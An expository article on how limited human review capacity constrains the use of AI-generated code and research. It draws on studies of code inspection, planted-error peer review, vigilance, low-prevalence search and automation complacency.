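# Human review capacity as a limit on research produced by AI

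## Why review can limit research done by AI

In a review, someone other than the producer examines a finished piece of work and decides whether others may use it. Referees read papers before a journal publishes them, programmers read one another's changes to a shared code base, and colleagues go over an experiment before they build on it. Each of these takes hours of expert reading. When research was also slow to produce, the amount to review stayed manageable. AI agents, which are language models that use tools in a loop to carry out long tasks with little supervision, can write code, run experiments, draft papers and attempt proofs in far less time than a person needs to read the result closely. If a person must review each result before anyone relies on it, reviewers' capacity to read limits the amount of usable research, however many agents are at work.

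The underlying idea dates back to at least 1971, when Herbert Simon, an economist and computer scientist, remarked that information consumes the attention of the people who receive it, so an abundance of information makes attention scarce. He added that a computer or a new department reduces the load on the rest of an organisation only if it takes in more information than it puts out. An agent that turns a one-sentence instruction into forty write-ups puts out more than it takes in, and so adds to the load on the people who have to read them.

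### What review is for

The most familiar purpose of review is finding errors. An error here means any fault that would change the decision to use a piece of work. This excludes a misspelt comment in a program but usually includes a wrong sign in the analysis.

Reviewers also decide which results are worth using. A correct result can still be trivial, already known or irrelevant, so reviewers would have to make this judgment even if a tool caught every error. The AI company Anthropic has had this problem with its own staff. In *When AI builds itself*, the company's account of how it uses its Claude models, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark describe a rapid increase in ideas, tools and simulations, far more than the company has the capacity to pursue.

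Review also spreads understanding, though this purpose is less visible. A programmer who reads a colleague's change learns how that part of the system works, and can repair it when the colleague is away. Favaro and Clark judge code by whether it works and, equally, by whether another engineer can understand it and build on it. They also quote an employee who, on days when everything breaks, realises "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". There may have been no missed error, but nobody had learned how the work fitted together.

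Finally, review assigns responsibility. Whoever approves a piece of work puts their name to it, so others know whom to ask when it fails. An automatic test can find an error without helping anyone understand the work or making anyone responsible for it, which is one reason it is hard to say in general how much of review a machine could take over.

### The author's check and the second check

Academic publishing assumes that the author checks the work and takes responsibility for it before reviewers check it independently. An author who has spent three months on an experiment has seen the failed runs and remembers which measurement looked odd and which step seemed doubtful. A reviewer sees only the finished paper, usually for a few hours, but has no stake in the result and may not share the author's blind spots.

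Researchers used to do much of their checking as they worked, since it is difficult to derive an equation by hand without looking at each line. A researcher who instructs an agent and receives a complete paper has not checked it in this way. They can still read the paper afterwards, but this is a separate task that takes additional time. Once a researcher can commission more work than they can read, some of it will go out without even their own check.

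Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, make this argument from experience, since their own agents produced within weeks what they estimate would take them months to review. They hold that no amount of later review can replace a check the author never made. This seems right as long as journals organise review the way they do now, though it is too strong if taken literally, because a referee could in principle redo everything the author should have done. That would take closer to the months an author needs than the hours a referee spends, and the author's check also kept weak work from reaching referees.

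Some scientists still do the first check. Google, Google DeepMind and the MIT FutureTech group surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite the survey's finding that, among respondents whose work AI had sped up, 46% spent more than a quarter of the time they saved checking the AI's output. The finding doesn't show whether that was enough time.

When a researcher reads work that an agent produced, the reading counts as review because the researcher did not produce the work. But if the researcher then submits the work to a journal under their own name, that reading has to serve as the author's check, and the referee still provides the independent review.

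### A team that can read a quarter of its output

Suppose a team's agents finish 40 experiments a day. Reading one experiment closely, including its code and logs, takes two hours, and the team's members can spare a total of 20 hours a day, so they can read 10. All numbers in this example are invented.

*Review capacity* is the amount of work that the available reviewers can examine to a stated depth in a given time. Here it is 20 hours a day, or 10 experiments at two hours each. *Review load* is the reviewer time that incoming work requires in a given time. Here it is 80 hours a day, for 40 experiments at two hours each. *Utilisation* is load divided by capacity, in this case 4. While utilisation stays above 1, the *backlog* of agents' work waiting for review grows. It grows by 30 experiments a day in this example and reaches 600 after 20 working days. If the agents then stopped, the members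 would need another 60 working days to clear it.

The words "to a stated depth" matter because the team could bring utilisation down to 1 by giving each experiment half an hour and reading all 40 every day. The backlog would stop growing, but the readers would be doing a different and probably worse job. For this reason, *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026), an economic model of peer review, distinguishes depth, the intensity of the scrutiny, from load, the reviewer time it takes. A broad project can take more time than a narrow one even when the reviewer examines it less deeply.

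Counting experiments instead of hours is also a simplification, since forty short reports may take at least as long to review as ten long ones. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) point out in *Managing Verification Debt* that a brief answer from an AI system may introduce an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long synthesis of familiar material may be easy to assess.

Now suppose that one experiment in ten contains a single error and the rest contain none. The share of reviewed items that contain an error is the *prevalence*, here 10%. In 20 working days the members read 200 experiments picked at random, and 20 of these contain an error. If the members find 14 of the 20 errors, their *detection rate*, the share of the errors present that a review finds, is 70%. If they also mark 9 of the 180 correct experiments as wrong, each of those is a *false alarm*, and the team loses a good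 result or at least spends time looking again.

| After 20 working days | Experiments | With an error |
|---|---|---|
| Produced | 800 | 80 |
| Read | 200 | 20 |
| Approved after reading | 177 | 6 |
| Unread (backlog) | 600 | 60 |

Review reduced the share of experiments that were wrong from 10% of those submitted to about 3% of those approved. But the agents made 80 errors in the period, and the reviewers caught 14 of them, fewer than a fifth, even though their detection rate was 70%. That rate applies only to the experiments they reviewed, and a team can easily mistake it for the share of all errors caught.

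Whether the 60 unread errors do harm depends on how the unread results are used. Celik and Al-Hashimi use the term *verification debt* for the checking still outstanding on work that people already rely on. Six hundred unread experiments sitting in a folder are only a backlog. If the agents design Tuesday's experiments around Monday's unread results, the team also takes on verification debt, because an error from Monday can spread into everything that follows and becomes harder to trace with each step.

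The team gains at most 10 usable experiments a day because people can read only that many and the team's rule is that nobody uses unread work. Doubling the number of agents would only make the backlog grow faster. The team could get past this limit by dropping the rule, reading less closely, or finding something other than a human reader to do part of the work. Each option has drawbacks, but the example can't show how serious they are because its numbers are invented.

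### How fast output is growing

The most direct figures come from software, though many are from companies that sell the tools. Anthropic says that, as of May 2026, Claude writes more than 80% of the lines of code the company merges to production, up from low single digits before February 2025. Its leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but those estimates include scripts and experimental code.

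The share has been lower elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Microsoft's chief executive had put it at about 30% in April 2025. It also reported that a study in *Science* had found that AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions that programmers in the United States put on GitHub, the main platform for sharing code. Only the *Science* figure comes from outside the companies. These numbers all measure slightly different things, and the older ones may already be out of date.

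The load on reviewers depends on the total amount of code, not the share written by AI. If AI wrote 80% of an unchanged amount of code, reviewers would have no more to read than before. But the volume has also grown. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Favaro and Clark warn that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity over quality. Quantity is still close to the right measure of a reviewer's burden, because somebody has to read the unnecessary code too. Favaro and Clark also report that GitHub saw roughly one billion commits, or saved sets of changes, in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, a pace of about 14 billion a year. Probably nobody reads most commits closely, so these figures indicate pressure on reviewers but do not measure their load.

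Anthropic has concluded that human code review "has become a new bottleneck" as more code moves through the company. It gives no queue lengths or waiting times with that statement. The reasoning behind it is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a share *r* of a process keeps its old speed and the rest becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*s*) times faster. Suppose review takes a fifth of the time needed to get a change into use. Agents that do everything else ten times faster would then make the whole process about 3.6 times faster, and infinitely fast agents would make it only 5 times faster.

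Submissions to scientific publishers are also rising. RELX (2026), the parent company of the publisher Elsevier, reports more than 4.2 million article submissions in 2025, about 20% more than the 3.5 million Achim gives for 2024. Springer Nature's submissions grew by more than 30% to 3.1 million, according to *Springer Nature’s 2025 Annual Report shows increased impact and value* (2026). Submissions to arXiv, a server where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review, rose 14.3%, from 248,823 in 2024 to 284,486 in 2025, according to Achim. By March 2026, arXiv had received 2.98 million submissions in more than 34 years, nearly a tenth of them in 2025 (*Monthly Submissions*, 2026). By comparison, Achim cites an estimate that the volume of scientific publications grew by 4–6% a year over much of the twentieth century.

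These totals can count a manuscript twice if one publisher rejects it and another then receives it. Growth also differs between publishers. MDPI, which publishes open-access journals, reported in *Scaling Open Access with Integrity* (2026) that its submissions rose 12% to more than 669,000.

Submissions are also rising for reasons other than AI. Frank Vrancken Peeters, the chief executive of Springer Nature, described several on the *Financial Results FY 2025 Conference Call* (2026). Research spending and the number of researchers have grown together over decades. Output has surged in China and is now rising in India, Turkey and Latin America. His company has also launched 50 journals and taken market share from competitors, which increases its own submissions but not the world's total. He said AI is already contributing too. He has reason to present growth to investors as healthy, but no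 obvious reason to invent the regional shift.

Separate evidence suggests that AI contributes to the rise in submissions. Achim cites an estimate by Kusumegi and colleagues that researchers who adopt language models then produce between 24% and 89% more manuscripts, depending on the field and the researcher. The engineering preprint server engrXiv (2025) described a flood of papers coherent enough to pass a casual glance, after which its moderators declined roughly half of all submissions. Nobody has yet determined how much of the rise at the large publishers comes from AI.

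Most of these submissions still had a human author who could have checked them. That is harder to assume when agents work on their own. In October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts at once. Celik and Al-Hashimi note that these were at different stages of verification.

Growth on this scale raises three questions. The first is how well review works at high volume, since people who read more, and faster, may find a smaller share of the errors. The second is what could replace reading everything, such as checking a random sample, using a rule that sends only some results to a person, or having an AI system check the work of other AI systems. The third is whether laboratories should slow automated research to the speed at which people can review it.

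## How many errors a careful reader finds in code and in papers

The readers in the invented team found 70% of the errors in the work they reviewed. In experiments where researchers planted the errors or already knew of them, real readers have rarely done that well, and one reader has typically found between a quarter and a third. Researchers can't calculate a detection rate for everyday review, because nobody knows how many errors the readers missed.

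### Inspections and reading speed

Michael Fagan, an engineer at IBM, set out the first widely used procedure for reading code in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976). A team of about four people has fixed roles: a moderator, the designer, the programmer who wrote the code, and a tester. Each member first studies the code alone. The team then meets for at most two hours at a time, and one member talks through the code while the others look for errors. They record each error without discussing how to fix it. The programmer fixes the errors afterwards, and the moderator checks the fixes.

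Fagan recommended that each person prepare at about 125 statements an hour and that the meeting cover about 150 an hour, so a team of four would spend nearly 60 hours of combined time on 1,000 statements. For one program at the insurer Aetna, Fagan reported that inspections of the design and the code found 82% of all the errors discovered by the end of six months' use. Errors still hidden by then aren't counted, so the true figure may be lower. The figure also reflects a whole team's work at two stages, so it is weak evidence of how many errors one person reading alone would find.

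Today a programmer usually reviews a colleague's change alone, on a screen. The most quoted figures on this lighter kind of review come from SmartBear, a company that sells software for it. *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006) describes its study of 2,500 reviews, covering 3.2 million lines of code, by 50 programmers at Cisco over ten months. Reviewers recorded the most errors per line in changes of under about 200 lines, and few in changes of more than 400. When they read faster than about 450 lines an hour, they recorded fewer errors per line than average in 87% of cases. SmartBear advised reading 200 to 400 lines at a sitting and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. The Cisco data can't support its claim that a reader who does this should find 70% to 90% of the errors, because nobody established how many errors the code contained.

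The same gap makes the finding about size hard to interpret. The number of errors a reader finds per line is the product of two things:

errors found per line = errors present per line × detection rate

Suppose a change of 100 lines contains 4 errors and a change of 1,000 lines contains 20. A reader who finds half the errors in each will record 20 per thousand lines in the small change and 10 per thousand in the large one, despite being equally good both times. This could easily happen in practice, since large changes often include code that somebody has moved, renamed or generated automatically, and such code may contain few errors. But the figures would look the same if both changes had equally many errors per line and the reader got tired. Reading speed is also hard to interpret, because reading slowly helps people find errors, but finding errors also slows them down, since they have to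 stop and write each one up.

*The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) estimates the share of errors that readers find. It uses records from the Personal Software Process, a training programme in which programmers log their errors and the stage at which they found each one. The log includes errors that programmers missed when reading the code but found when compiling or testing, so it gives at least an approximate total. At 200 lines an hour or slower, readers found more than half of the errors in code and nearly two-thirds of those in designs. Faster reading was associated with a lower share, even after Kemerer and Paulk allowed for differences in programmers' ability.

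These are among the highest detection rates for anyone reading alone, but they come from programmers checking their own small course exercises, not from independent reviewers. The programmers' logs also include slips that a compiler would catch. The reading speed is probably the more useful result. At 200 lines an hour, a reader needs ten hours to review a 2,000-line change, and an agent can produce several such changes in a day.

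In *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, Bosu, Greiler and Bird (2015) trained a program to classify about 1.5 million review comments at Microsoft by whether they were useful to the person who wrote the code. They found that the share of useful comments was smaller when a change touched more files. This is consistent with the idea that large changes tire reviewers, but a comment can be useful without pointing out an error, and the study did not count the errors that reviewers missed.

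*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. Management had told them to use AI to double their output of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a code base. They roughly did so, and the additional pull requests were larger than before. Each reviewer handled about twice as many. The share of changes that programmers later had to undo stayed flat, as did the number of later fixes. That is mildly reassuring, but it could mean that reviewers kept up, that automated reviewers (which by then covered more pull requests than people did) filled the gap, or that the errors had yet to surface. The study had no set of known errors, so it could not distinguish between these explanations.

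### Reading code that contains known errors

Edmundson and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, hired 30 developers to look for security errors in a small web application. The researchers knew of seven errors, of which the average developer found 2.33. Nobody found all seven, and one in five developers found none. More experienced developers did not do reliably better, so giving the hardest reviews to senior staff may not solve the problem.

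In *Associating working memory capacity and code change ordering with code review performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019) tested the effect of size more directly by giving 50 developers, most of them professionals, small and large changes containing known errors. The developers found a significantly larger share of the errors in the small changes, a difference that a lower density of errors in large changes can't explain. The small and large changes contained different errors, though, so some of the gap may come from how hard each error was to spot. Developers with more working memory were better at finding errors that a reader can notice only by connecting distant parts of the code, but working memory made almost no difference for errors visible in one place. Large changes leave more room for errors that span distant parts.

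The clearest evidence that reviewers' attention declines as they read comes from *First Come First Served* (2022). Fregnan and colleagues asked 106 developers to review the same code change and varied only the order of the files. The odds of finding an error were 64% lower when its file came last than when it came first. A reader with an even chance of catching the error in the first file would have about a one in four chance of catching it in the last.

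The errors a reader finds also depend heavily on what they are looking for. In *Less is More*, Braz and colleagues (2022) gave developers code with a security error and told some of them to pay attention to security. That instruction raised their chances of finding the error about eightfold, and adding a detailed checklist brought no clear further gain. A low detection rate therefore doesn't always mean that readers lack the skill, since many of these developers could recognise the error but had been reading for something else.

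### Planted errors in papers

Medical journals have run the largest experiments of this kind, partly because editors can send a manuscript with planted errors to hundreds of their regular reviewers. For *Who reviews the reviewers?* (1998), Baxt and colleagues wrote up a fictitious trial of propranolol for migraine with 10 major and 13 minor errors and sent it to the reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The 203 who replied found about a third of the major errors on average, and two-thirds of them did not notice that the results failed to support the manuscript's conclusions.

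In the same year, Godlee and colleagues described an experiment at the *BMJ*, the British medical journal, in *Effect on the quality of peer review of blinding reviewers and asking them to sign their reports*. They inserted eight weaknesses into a paper and received 221 reports, which mentioned two of the eight on average. Some reviewers found four or five, and quite a few found none. Neither hiding the authors' identities from reviewers nor requiring reviewers to sign their reports changed the number of errors they found.

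The *BMJ* then tried training reviewers. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three published trials and sent them to about 600 reviewers over most of a year. After the first paper, one group attended a full-day workshop, another received a self-teaching package, and a control group received no training. Between 418 and 522 reviewers completed a review of each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a later critique of peer review.

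| Experiment | Reviewers | Major errors planted | Average found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 203 | 10 | 34% |
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 | 8 | 2 (25%) |
| Schroter and colleagues, paper 1 | 418–522 | 9 | 2.58 (29%) |
| Paper 2 | 418–522 | 9 | 2.71 (30%) |
| Paper 3 | 418–522 | 9 | 3.0 (33%) |

*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review from 2016, gives average times in the *BMJ* training trial of 117 minutes for trained reviewers and 109 for the rest, so these reviewers weren't skimming. The invented team spends about as long, two hours, on each experiment.

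The reviewers were much better at catching some errors than others. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, found that the most frequently detected error in all three papers was biased randomisation, meaning a faulty method of assigning patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection spotted it. They were especially likely to miss errors about the study's context. A referee can learn to check randomisation from any textbook on trials, but catching errors of context requires knowing the surrounding literature or looking it up. An agent that misdescribes earlier work, or tests a question someone has already settled, would be making the kind of error that is harder to catch.

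Training helped a little. On the second paper, two to three months after training, the self-taught group found 3.14 of the nine major errors and the workshop group 2.96, compared with 2.13 for the control group. Six months after training, the figures were 3.37, 3.18 and 2.71, and the difference was no longer significant once Schroter and colleagues had adjusted for each reviewer's initial performance and for the number of comparisons. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, which reviews the evidence up to April 2022, is slightly more favourable. It concludes with low certainty that training may help slightly, and reports 3.25 errors found by trained reviewers and 2.7 by untrained ones, figures that seem to come from that last test. In both accounts, trained reviewers missed nearly two-thirds of the major errors.

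### Reviewers who stop early

Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, reviewed a paper for the *BMJ* without knowing that it was part of an experiment. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, she recalled telling the editors that the paper was beyond repair, listing three fatal errors and offering to look more closely if they wanted more, which they never asked her to do. Her score in the experiment would have been three errors out of eight, but she had stopped because she already had enough to reject the paper.

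Schroter and colleagues accept that some of their reviewers may also have stopped listing errors once they had enough to reject the paper. This is probably not the main reason for the low counts, because reviewers who rejected the paper reported more errors than those who wanted it revised or accepted, who had no reason to stop. In the experiment by Baxt and colleagues, reviewers who recommended rejection found 39% of the major errors, those who recommended revision 30%, and those who recommended acceptance 17%. The *BMJ* trial shows the same pattern. A reviewer who asks for revisions is supposed to list what needs revising, so 30% is probably a fair estimate of what such a reviewer finds. Reviewers who recommended rejection may well have noticed errors they didn't report, and their true rate could be a good deal higher than 39%.

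The number of errors found varied more between reviewers than chance alone would produce. If every reviewer had the same 29% chance of finding each of the nine errors, independently of the others, the number found would have a standard deviation of about 1.4. *Keep calm and carry on* reports 1.9 for the first paper. Some reviewers were more skilled or took more care, and some presumably stopped early.

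Greenhalgh's objection applies more strongly to the choice of measure. A journal mostly needs to know whether to publish, and one fatal error is enough to settle that. Reviewers were much better at this decision than their detection rate suggests. On the second *BMJ* paper, 76% of the untrained reviewers correctly recommended rejection, although they had found fewer than a quarter of the major errors.

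If a reviewer marks three of the nine errors in an agent's paper, the agent can fix those three within minutes and resubmit. The paper then has six errors, and the easiest ones to find are gone. A reviewer who relied on spotting one obvious error would be less likely to find one the second time.

### Planted errors and natural ones

An experimenter who plants errors decides how many there are and how obvious to make them, and fourteen in one paper is a lot. Schroter and colleagues say that the *BMJ*'s reviewers would not normally receive papers this poor, and that the topics may have been outside their expertise. Some reviewers found the original articles, and either assumed that published work must be sound or guessed that errors had been planted and looked harder. Some of these factors would raise the number of errors found and others would lower it, and nobody can say which had the strongest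 effect.

Readers do no better in experiments with naturally occurring errors, which avoid the problem of choosing what to plant. In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015) used a published study of stem cells for heart failure that contained 39 discrepancies, or pairs of statements that cannot both be true. For example, one table gives a change from 1,546 to 1,539 as −29.3. The study had been through peer review, and the journal had re-examined it and its statistics after complaints. The researchers asked 260 readers to search the tables and figures for discrepancies. On average, readers found 4.7% of the discrepancies, and 62% of readers found none.

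That number overstates how bad expert review is. Half the readers were medical students, and the typical reader spent 20 minutes. Readers who had published research and spent at least that long found 11.5% of the errors. Many also admitted afterwards that they had been comparing the treatment groups or thinking about the conclusions, and only 30% had searched both of the first two tables for discrepancies, as asked. Still, the task needed little more than arithmetic and the patience to check each number. For example, a proportion of 18.1% is impossible in a group of 200 patients, since each patient counts for half a percentage point.

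Another experiment used 119 real manuscripts reporting clinical trials. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* compared the journals' ordinary referees with junior researchers who had never reviewed a trial. The junior researchers took a short online course and used a tool that guided them through nine items, such as how the trial assigned patients to groups. Two experts judged each manuscript to set the correct answers. The junior researchers caught 84% of the inadequately reported items, and the ordinary referees caught 19%. The junior researchers also wrongly flagged 37% of the adequately reported items, compared with 20% for the ordinary referees.

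The referees objected to adequate items about as often as to inadequate ones, so their comments gave almost no information about which items were adequate. But referees choose what to write about, and many probably considered a missing detail less important than the quality of the trial. An omission in a report is also not always an error that would change a decision. As with the developers whom Braz and colleagues told to look for security errors, people were far better at answering a narrow question when they were asked it directly.

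Reviewers may also check a paper less carefully when its result is positive. Emerson and colleagues sent each of 210 reviewers one of two versions of a trial report that differed only in whether the treatment worked. According to *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary by the European Association of Science Editors, reviewers found more errors in the version that reported no difference and rated the methods higher in the positive version.

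None of these papers came from an agent. Gusev and Bernal Neira say they have found no major scientific error in the part of their agents' output that they have checked so far. A reader with a 30% detection rate would have a 70% chance of finding no major error in a paper that contains exactly one. Gusev and Bernal Neira may well do better in their own fields. Some of the results have also been verified by a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. For the other results, the strength of their statement as evidence depends on their detection rate, which nobody knows.

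### Adding readers

Adding a second reader increases the share of errors found. If two readers each find 30% of the errors independently, both miss a given error with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so together they find 51%. In general, *n* independent readers who each have detection rate *p* find 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ of the errors. At a 30% detection rate, three readers find 66% and five find 83%.

The hypothetical team can read 200 experiments in 20 working days, of which 20 contain an error. At the more realistic detection rate of 30%, it would find 6 of these errors, and nearly 8% of the experiments it approved would be wrong, compared with about 3% at the original 70%. A second reader takes as long as the first, so if two people read each experiment, the team gets through only 100, with 10 errors among them, and finds about 5. It then produces half as much usable work, but only about 6% of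 what it approves is wrong. Whether the second reader is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong result does once others build on it.

Even this assumes the readers are independent, and they usually aren't, because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose half the errors are easy and half are hard, and each reader finds 55% of the easy ones and 5% of the hard ones. One reader still finds 30% overall, but the second mostly finds easy errors that the first has already caught.

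| Readers | All errors equally hard | Half easy, half hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 45% |
| 3 | 66% | 53% |
| 5 | 83% | 60% |
| 10 | 97% | 70% |

Two readers together find a fraction 1 − (1 − *p*)² − *V* of the errors, where *p* is the average detection rate and *V* is the variance of that rate from one error to another. The loss is therefore *V*, which is 0.0625 in the example and accounts for the drop from 51% to about 45%. With ten readers the loss is much larger, and nearly all the errors still undiscovered are hard to find.

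In an extreme case, 82% of the 260 readers of the stem-cell paper missed even the discrepancy noticed most often. None of them noticed that the paper implied a patient had a heart-failure grade of −24.8, on a scale with no negative values. If every discrepancy had been equally hard to notice, with each reader having a 4.7% chance of noticing it, the probability that all 260 would miss a given one would have been about four in a million. Cole and colleagues conclude that readers who find a problem in a published paper need a way to tell other readers, who are unlikely to find it themselves.

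Readers can also share blind spots for reasons unrelated to the error. They may have had the same training or instructions, or the second may have read the first one's comments. An organisation can probably reduce the overlap in their findings by asking one reader to check the statistics and another to check the code. With no overlap, two readers who each find 30% of all the errors would find 60% together, which is more than independent readers would. Fagan's inspection teams did something similar by including both a designer and a tester.

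A reader who starts from an AI system's review may lose that advantage. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano et al., 2024), 29 experienced programmers reviewed code containing known errors, some with an automatically generated review and some without. Those who had one concentrated on the places it pointed to and searched less elsewhere. They reported more minor errors but no more of the serious ones, and they saved no time.

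## Why errors are missed when most of the work is correct

In the studies that tested peer reviewers with planted errors, every manuscript contained at least one error. But a reviewer of agents' output may read dozens of correct results between errors, and that number will grow if the agents improve.

Three effects can lower a reader's detection rate when most of the work is correct. In the *low-prevalence effect*, people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In the *vigilance decrement*, they miss a larger share the longer they spend on the task. In *automation complacency*, they check a machine's work less because the machine is usually right. These effects can occur separately. For example, a rested reader who has just started checking a colleague's handwritten proofs could still show the low-prevalence effect. Distinguishing the effects helps in choosing a remedy, since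 a break may restore attention but won't change how rare the errors are.

### Clocks, pictures and mammograms

In 1943, Norman Mackworth began investigating why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. In his 1948 clock test, people spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in short steps and responded whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. Their attention declined after 30 minutes, according to *Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task*.

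*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes vigilance tasks, where a signal such as a double jump is over in an instant, from screening, where an expert can study an image until they choose to move on. Reviewing research is more like screening, because a reader who passes over a wrong sign can go back to it. Still, the developers were less likely to find an error in the last file than in the first, which suggests that a similar decline happens when people read at their own pace.

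*Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) showed that people miss a larger share of targets in screening-type searches when targets are rare. Observers looked for tools in cluttered pictures. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, they missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

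The best field test comes from breast cancer screening. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 hospital radiologists. They spread these cases over nine months, so that only about 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read all 100 cases in a single session, with cancer in half the cases, they missed 12%. Of the 15 cancers missed during normal work, seven were found by all six radiologists in the later session.

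The two settings differed in more than prevalence, because the radiologists knew that the later session was an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. Their argument is plausible, and the result agrees with the laboratory work, but the study can't show that rarity caused the whole difference.

A particular kind of error can also be far rarer than errors in general. If a team's agents make an error in one experiment out of ten, test data may leak into the training data in only one out of a thousand. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches by players of a baggage-screening game. Players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for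 Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

### How much suspicion is enough

Signal detection theory, a standard account of decisions under uncertainty, separates two reasons for missing an error. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is how well a reader can tell wrong work from correct work. The *criterion* is how much suspicion the reader needs before objecting. A reader who starts to need stronger grounds for objecting can miss more errors even if their sensitivity hasn't changed. *Beyond detection rate* makes this point about the vigilance decrement, the fall in detection rate over time on a task, which isn't enough by itself to show whether a reader is tired or has become more cautious about objecting.

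Suppose that each item leaves the reader with some level of suspicion. For correct items the levels follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and for wrong items the same curve with mean d′. If a share *p* of the items is wrong, the reader who minimises the total cost of mistakes objects whenever suspicion exceeds

criterion = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[ (1 − *p*)/*p* × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) ]

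Suppose a reviewer's sensitivity to errors is d′ = 2, and missing an error is as bad as flagging a correct item. When half the items are wrong, the best criterion for flagging an item is 1, and 84% of wrong items exceed it. When one item in a hundred is wrong, the best criterion rises to about 3.3, and only about 10% of wrong items exceed it.

| Share of items wrong | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Detection rate | False alarms among correct items |
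|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 1 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 1 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 10 | 44% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 99 | 84% | 16% |

Detecting only 10% of errors is the best policy when a miss is as bad as a false alarm, although it looks like negligence. Among 1,000 items of which 10 are wrong, a reader following this policy catches one error and makes between nine and ten mistakes in all, nearly all of them misses. A reader who kept the criterion of 1 would catch eight errors but raise 157 false alarms. Approving everything unread would produce exactly 10 mistakes, so reading is hardly worth the effort when a miss is no worse than a false alarm.

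Misses and false alarms are rarely equally bad. At 1% prevalence, the ideal reader catches 44% of the errors if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and if it is 99 times as bad, the effect of rarity disappears. In the clinic, the radiologists caught 70% of the cancers and wrongly flagged 20% of the healthy cases. The same equations imply that they set their criterion as if a missed cancer were about 80 times as bad as a false alarm. That is a rough calculation from a small study, but it would explain why they missed far fewer cancers than an ideal reader who considered both mistakes equally bad.

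The criterion explains only some of the misses. By the same calculation, the radiologists' sensitivity was about 1.8 in the laboratory and 1.4 in the clinic, though the difference in false alarms used in that estimate wasn't statistically significant. People also seem to search less thoroughly when they expect to find nothing. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) describes both a stricter criterion and shorter searches as typical when targets are rare. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, attributes the misses to drifting attention instead.

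Eye tracking can separate some of these explanations. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 32 students search for rare letters among similar ones. In the ordinary condition, the students missed 32% of the targets, and they had never looked directly at more than half of the targets they missed. Penalizing misses more heavily might make a reader object to a doubtful line sooner, but it will only help with a line the reader never reached if it also makes them read further.

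### Checking a machine that is usually right

Reviewers also miss errors when they trust the source too much, a problem called automation complacency. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency appears when several tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not cure it. They distinguish it from *automation bias*, where a person follows a machine's wrong advice or fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. Neither training nor instructions prevent that bias. A researcher who reviews one agent's results while directing five others is working under the conditions in which they found complacency.

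Checking a reliable machine less can be sensible. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who chooses how long to check an AI draft. Longer checking is more likely to find an error, but with diminishing returns. In the paper's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average if there is one, fixing it takes ten, and a missed error takes up 600 minutes later. When 10% of drafts contain an error, the best plan is to check each for about 12 minutes, which finds 92% of the errors. When 1% do, the best plan is to check each for less than a minute, which finds only 15%.

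In both cases about 0.85% of the drafts go out with an error. Under the model's assumptions, a more accurate AI lets the worker finish sooner but doesn't lower this error rate until the AI's own error rate falls below 0.85%, when checking is no longer worthwhile. A low detection rate therefore doesn't by itself show that readers have become careless. But if the error rate stays constant while output grows, the number of errors grows too. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, objects on these grounds to judging oversight by the error rate alone, since the absolute number of serious failures may be what matters.

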